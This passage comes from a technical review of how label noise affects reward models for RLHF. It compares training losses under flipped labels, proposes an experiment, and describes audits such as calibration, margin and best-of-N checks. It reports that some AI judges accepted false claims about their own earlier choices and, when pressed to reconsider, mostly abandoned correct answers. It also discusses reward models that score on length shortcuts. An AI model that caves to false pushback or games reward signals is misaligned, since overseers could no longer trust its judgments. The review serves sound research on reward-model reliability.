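Changing the data had a larger effect than most changes to the loss. Gemma-2-27B scored 88.1 when trained on a common mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on the 378,000 pairs and 93.8 on the selected 80,000. The selected data included about 5,000 prompts that might overlap with RewardBench. Removing most of them raised the score to 94.3, an increase as large as the gap between the logistic and hinge losses.

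Wang and colleagues also compared losses on cleaned data, but they searched for a suitable learning rate for each loss. Three to five annotators rated one response in each pair as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings, then dropped pairs with a wide spread or an average near zero, leaving 6,766 training pairs.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares three losses for training Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model. The logistic loss scored 91.5 on RewardBench. A margin version, −log σ(z − m), which requires a wider gap for stronger preferences, also scored 91.5. A scaled version, which multiplies the logistic loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the three losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 respectively, so the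 starting point mattered about as much as the loss.

The scaled loss makes good use of careful judgments, but it could amplify errors in noisy ones. If an annotator accidentally clicks "much better" for the wrong response, the loss triples the weight of that mistake. Averaging several annotators' ratings makes such a label unlikely in this dataset.

### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Duan, Rong and colleagues came closer to a fair test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). They uniformly flipped 25% of the labels in 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, then trained two models with about 2 billion parameters for two passes over the data.

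The paper's own method, BNRM, keeps the logistic loss but changes how the model produces a score. Each score is a weighted sum of non-negative factors, and a penalty pushes most factors toward zero. This is meant to stop the model from relying on incidental features such as length. The table gives average RewardBench scores without and with the added flips.

| Model and training pairs | Logistic | Margin | Label smoothing | BNRM |
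|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 64.5 → 61.1 | 66.1 → 62.1 | 61.1 → 65.8 | 72.5 → 67.6 |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 68.2 → 67.3 | 70.2 → 69.4 | 70.6 → 66.8 | 73.2 → 70.5 |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 75.7 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 73.9 | 76.6 → 74.7 | 79.7 → 80.6 |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 77.5 → 76.4 | 74.6 → 75.4 | 79.2 → 78.4 | 79.5 → 79.5 |

These scores are erratic. Flipping a quarter of the labels appears to have raised label smoothing's score by 4.7 points in one case, while the logistic loss's scores fell by 0.9 to 8.2 points. Most of the largest drop came from Reasoning, where accuracy fell from 75.0 to 53.0.

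Accuracy on 8,000 held-out Unified-Feedback pairs was steadier. The flips lowered it by 2.1 to 3.3 points with the logistic loss and by 1.4 to 2.6 points with BNRM. BNRM was more accurate with and without the flips, but only slightly less sensitive to them. It also used five times the baselines' learning rate, so faster training may explain some of its advantage.

The margin loss was surprisingly robust on the held-out pairs, with changes from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.3. This may be because the margin makes the logistic loss straighter over typical gaps, and so closer to the symmetric unhinged loss. With m = 3, the slope is 1.00 at z = −4 and 0.27 at z = 4, so about 3.7 correct labels cancel a wrong one, far fewer than without the margin. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

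Duan and colleagues also varied the flip rate from 10% to 40% using the smaller dataset and the older Gemma model. At 40%, BNRM improved on the logistic baseline by up to 16.7% and did about as well as the baseline did at 10% to 20%.

### Random labels on a seven-level scale

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded level. The model also learns the boundaries between levels.

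Some labels were replaced with one of seven preference levels, drawn at random. If a label originally favored one response, three of the levels reverse the preference, one makes it a tie and three keep its direction. Replacing 50% of labels therefore reverses about 21% of them, compared with 25% if there were only two options.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Changed to ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
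|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points.

They also tried moving labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. RewardBench scores were 0.808 with 75% of labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so the 3.8-point difference probably reflects variation between runs. The drop at 25% random labels could also be partly chance, though the continued decline at 50% and 75% is harder to attribute to chance.

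A model trained entirely on random labels still scored 0.668 on Reasoning. It had learned nothing about quality from those labels, so a model can score well in a benchmark category for reasons unrelated to quality.

The noise experiments didn't include a logistic baseline, so they don't show whether the seven-level loss is more robust. On clean labels, the average size of a wrong gap on RewardBench was 3.83 with the logistic loss and 0.50 with the new one. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the smaller average as less severe errors, but they didn't rescale the scores, and the two losses may put them on different scales.

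### PaTaRM and labels that carry no information

Jian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write grading criteria for a response and then score it. The model earns a reward when it scores the preferred response above the rejected response's average score. The reward for each score is capped, which limits the influence of any one label, much as a bounded loss does.

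Jian and colleagues compared the PaTaRM method with a logistic reward model on data with randomly flipped labels. The logistic model's best RewardBench accuracy fell steadily as the flip rate rose, reaching chance when half the labels were flipped. PaTaRM's best accuracy was higher with 10% to 20% of labels flipped than with none. The researchers suggest that mild noise discourages shortcuts. But choosing each model's best result on the test benchmark favors lucky checkpoints, so a small improvement is weak evidence for this.

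When 50% of the labels were flipped, PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then partly recovered. Uniform flips at that rate leave no information about which response is better, so the model can't have learned to rank responses from the labels. The recovery must come from abilities the model already had, and Jian and colleagues also attribute it to the model's earlier training.

A second baseline, which reads both responses and picks the better one, started at 81.4% accuracy. At step 64, it reached 86.2% with clean labels and 84.0% with 20% of labels flipped. At step 160, it reached 86.5% with clean labels, 87.2% with 20% flipped and 49.9% with 50% flipped. This fits the theory that moderate uniform flips slow learning before they change what a model learns. The baseline differs from an ordinary reward model, so its results don't settle which pairwise loss to use.

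### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare the probit, fidelity, sigmoid and mixture losses on a language reward model. The URM experiments included the mixture likelihood but not the other three. Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss on separate reward models, but only with handwritten digits. CleanRM used labels on single responses instead of pairs.

A small experiment could fill this gap by adapting the setup of Aouad and colleagues, in which a large reward model acts as the true judge. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and generated 600 responses to each with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A cheaper version needs only 60 responses per prompt, arranged in 30 pairs:

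1. Use 700 prompts for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. This gives 21,000, 3,000 and 6,000 pairs.
2. Draw training and validation labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the judge's scores. Then flip none of them, 20% uniformly, or 38% on the closer half and 2% on the rest.
3. Train a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the logistic, probit, fidelity, sigmoid and mixture losses for three passes, saving it after each pass.
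4. For each loss and type of error, try three learning rates and choose the best rate and number of passes on the noisy validation labels. Then train with five new seeds.
5. Measure how often each model agrees with the judge's ranking on the test pairs. Also let it choose the best of the 60 responses to each test prompt, and record the judge's score for its choice.

The mixture likelihood should use ε = 0.2 in both noisy conditions, since a developer would usually know only the average noise rate. Choosing the number of passes separately for each loss makes the comparison fairer, because training with the logistic loss can then stop before the model memorizes many labels.

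This design requires 120 training runs. Duan and colleagues took 3.9 hours to train a 2-billion-parameter model for one pass over nearly 80,000 pairs. Scaling by model size and number of pairs, each run should take about an hour on the same hardware, or five days in total. Generating and scoring the responses would take additional time.

The theory predicts that with uniform flips, the five losses should differ little after one pass, and the logistic and probit losses should fall behind by the third pass as the network memorizes labels. It also predicts that the mixture likelihood should lose some of its advantage when errors cluster on close pairs, because no single ε fits every pair. If the logistic loss does as well as the rest when the stopping point is chosen separately for each loss, early stopping would be a simpler remedy than a new loss.

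## Checking a trained reward model for damage that accuracy hides

Wrong labels can weaken a reward model and alter many of its rankings while barely changing its pairwise accuracy. The fullest evidence comes from *Aligning to Illusions*, in which Wenbin Wu swapped the choices of human annotators and AI judges, then trained reward models on swapped labels.

### Annotators and AI judges overlook swapped choices

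Wu hired 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of responses each from the HH dataset. After some choices, a second page showed the selected response and asked why the person had chosen it. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the rejected response instead. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The second page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

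This means that asking annotators to confirm or explain their recorded choices would miss most reversed labels. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after people had chosen. Comparing each written reason with both responses could catch some errors, since in 34.5% of the swaps people raised no objection but gave a reason that fitted their original choice. Annotators might also notice more reversals with tools that keep both responses on screen than they did on Wu's second page.

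Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges, telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some relied on rereading their own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 1.5% of the time, but 51.7% of the time when its first answer contained only its choice. When Wu instead named the right choice but urged the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. A developer who wants to check an AI judge's label should ask for a fresh judgment instead of questioning the old one.

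### Margins halve before accuracy falls much

For the third experiment, Wu randomly swapped 0% to 50% of HH's training labels and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters for one pass with the logistic loss. According to curves fitted to the results, the average margin on test pairs halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The table gives other results.

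| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the unswapped model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

The drop in accuracy is a net figure. With 10% of labels swapped, about 6.1% of test pairs went from matching the test label to contradicting it, and about 5.2% went the other way. Two models trained on the same labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so not all of the 11.3% that changed is damage from the swaps.

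Errors in the test labels also hide part of the drop in accuracy. If 25% of HH's test labels are wrong, a measured drop of 0.9 points corresponds to 1.8 points on clean labels, and a measured drop of 4.5 points corresponds to 9. The same errors shrink every model's average margin by the same factor, so they don't affect the point at which the margin halves.

### Why the two measures come apart

Under the logistic loss, uniform label flips pull every fitted probability toward 50% but not past it. For example, if three pairs have true gaps of 0.5, 2 and 4, a flip rate of 16% reduces the fitted gaps to 0.34, 1.15 and 1.57. The average gap falls by more than half, but all three pairs are still ranked correctly. Accuracy falls only because data are limited, so random variation in the scores reverses more of the close pairs as the gaps shrink.

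Rescaling the scores could restore the average margin but not the relative sizes of the margins. In the example, the widest margin was 8 times the narrowest before the flips and 4.7 times after. The lasting damage is this uneven shrinkage and the reversed pairs.

In theory, a gap halves at a flip rate of about 10% if it was 4 with unswapped labels, 20% if it was 2, and 25% if the pair was nearly tied. The smaller model's 16.3% fits this range, but the larger model's 32.6% doesn't, because every gap should have at least halved by the time the flip rate reaches 25%. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust. Another possibility is that the optimizer partly made up for the weaker signal during the single pass, since it usually rescales weak gradients.

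### A puzzling result on close pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, selecting the pairs by margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, and the smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently.

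Other evidence suggests the opposite. Brocai and Becker found that errors on wide-gap pairs damage a ranking most, but they were combining a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of texts, so their errors couldn't spread to new texts as a reward model's can. That difference may explain part of the conflict. It doesn't explain the robot experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, in which reversing the 25% of pairs with the widest gaps ruined the trained robots' performance.

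Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. This is true of correct labels, but once the model ranks a clear pair correctly, reversing that pair's label produces about twice as large a gradient as reversing the label on a close pair. Sorting the pairs in the wrong direction would produce exactly Wu's pattern. Until someone repeats the experiment, Wu's result is a weak reason to worry less about errors on obvious pairs.

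### How reward errors reach the policy

To test whether the damage affects the responses users receive, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best one. A model trained on unswapped labels then scored the picks. When the selecting model was also trained on unswapped labels, its picks scored 0.335 higher than a random response. This gain shrank as the swap rate rose and reached zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

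The scores that the selecting models gave their chosen responses rose with the number of responses to choose from at every swap rate, including 50%. This happens with any scorer, so a rising reward is not evidence that selection is working. For example, the highest of 64 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

The main weakness of this test is that the final judge was the same kind of model as the selecting models and was trained on the same data, so it could share their biases. The results also come from one dataset, two small models and one loss. HH already contained some wrong labels before the swap. If 15% were wrong, swapping 16.3% of the labels would have brought the total to about 26%.

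Reinforcement learning experiments also show harm from label errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* trained reward models on flipped labels and used them to train policies. With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy's safety score on HarmBench was 0.727 with ordinary reward model training and 0.745 with SelectiveRM. On FFT, another safety test, the scores were 0.217 and 0.268. CleanRM's gains on HarmBench, described earlier, were larger. The SelectiveRM comparison doesn't include a policy trained with unflipped labels, so it shows that handling the errors helps but not how much harm they cause.

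Accuracy can rise even as a model's responses get worse. When *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) added label noise to a variant of DPO, the model's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly while the win rate of its responses tended to fall. The paper suggests that the noise kept the model from overfitting to weak preferences.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts results depends on how a developer uses its scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared benchmark scores with best-of-16 selection for 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87. It also used 17 of the models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some top-scoring models failed to improve the policy because they were built on a different base model from the policy.

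Reinforcement learning needs a reward model whose scores differ among the responses the policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training slows down when the variance of these scores is low, however accurate the reward model is. In their experiment, a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than models with 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's responses and variances of 0.314 to 0.630. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. With longer training, the true quality of the policy's responses stalled sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

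*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes on theoretical grounds that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee an expected true reward close to the best possible.

### An audit for any loss

The checks below need a few hundred pairs that careful judges have labeled, on prompts outside the training data.

**Margin distribution.** Under the logistic loss, margins that stay small even on obvious pairs suggest flipped labels, so it helps to plot obvious and close pairs separately. In Wu's experiment, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39.0% without swaps to almost zero with 50% swaps. But short training or deliberately softened targets can also keep margins small. When *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* replaced hard labels with target probabilities below 100% under five training methods, average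 margins shrank by 7% to 22%, while accuracy stayed within one point.

Bounded losses such as sigmoid and fidelity exaggerate the gaps between scores, so wide margins under these losses don't show that a reward model is good. Before comparing two models, a developer should multiply one model's scores by a constant so that their average absolute margins match, then compare them on different prompts, as *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* did. *RewardBench 2* includes a test that doesn't need a common scale. It checks whether, for a request with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, the score gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones.

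**Accuracy by difficulty.** Grouping pairs by an independent judge's estimate of the quality gap between the two responses shows where the errors fall. The model's own margin is unsuitable for this because pairs it got confidently wrong would count as easy. Low accuracy on close pairs is normal. Errors on obvious pairs suggest a scoring bug or a learned bias, and accuracy clearly below 50% in any group suggests that most of that group's labels were reversed or that the model relies on a misleading feature. Duan and colleagues report that an ordinary logistic model was right on 76.4% of easy pairs in RM-Bench but only 33.6% of hard pairs, in which style favors the worse response. Its overall accuracy of 57.3% largely hides this difference.

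Accuracy should also be reported separately for each topic. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced up to 75% of labels with random ones, accuracy on safety pairs never fell below 74.3%, but it dropped more on difficult chat and reasoning pairs. These accuracies are comparable across losses if ties count as half right. Otherwise, a bounded loss with capped scores can look better or worse depending on how the software breaks ties.

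Correlating the margin with the difference in length within each pair can show whether a reward model relies on length. Pooling scores from different prompts can mislead, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes no preference. A correlation stronger than an independent judge's on the same pairs suggests that the model uses length as a shortcut. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the choice of model also affects the correlation. On the hard pairs, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for Duan and colleagues' logistic model and 0.123 for their BNRM model, which was trained on the same data.

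Rank correlation is safer for bounded losses, which can stretch a few score gaps far more than others. It shouldn't be compared with ordinary correlation, though. *Aligning to Illusions* describes the link with length as growing from 0.16 to 0.39, but the first number is an ordinary correlation and the second is a rank correlation. A more direct check is to lengthen or reformat a response without improving it and see how far its score moves relative to a typical margin.

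One check is to train at least three reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and count how often they order a pair the same way. Disagreement on obvious pairs suggests that the models are memorizing individual labels or have too little data. With the sigmoid loss, it may only mean that training reached different solutions from different starting points. Repeating the runs with the logistic loss helps to tell these causes apart. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are good, because they can all learn the same bias.

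Raw scores are a poor way to measure agreement between reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen language model and found that the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4. Some of that variance could be harmless, because a layer can shift all its scores by the same amount without changing how it ranks responses.

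**Calibration on clean pairs.** This check converts the gaps to probabilities, using the formula for the loss, and compares them with the careful judges' choices. If a logistic model predicts 74% where the judges prefer the response 90% of the time, flipped labels are a likely cause. Overconfidence suggests memorization or, with the mixture likelihood, an assumed flip rate that is too high. With the fidelity loss, overconfidence may only mean that someone forgot to halve the gaps. Poor calibration under the sigmoid loss is little evidence of label errors.

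**Best-of-N with an independent judge.** For each of 200 prompts, the reward model picks the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 generated responses, and people or an unrelated model score its picks. Scores that stay flat as the number of responses grows mean that the reward model ranks these responses no better than chance. Scores that rise and then fall suggest that stronger selection is finding responses the model overrates. The judge should not share training labels or a base model with the reward model. Aouad and colleagues used a judge from a different model family than their reward models, but it had also supplied the training labels.

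Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so its results are comparable across losses. For reinforcement learning, the developer should also check the spread of scores among the policy's own responses to each prompt, after putting the models' scores on a common scale. A bounded loss can push scores into two distant clusters, as the unhinged loss did with the handwritten digits when its scores were capped. The overall variance then looks adequate, but responses within a cluster receive almost the same reward, so a policy whose responses all fall in one cluster has little to learn from.
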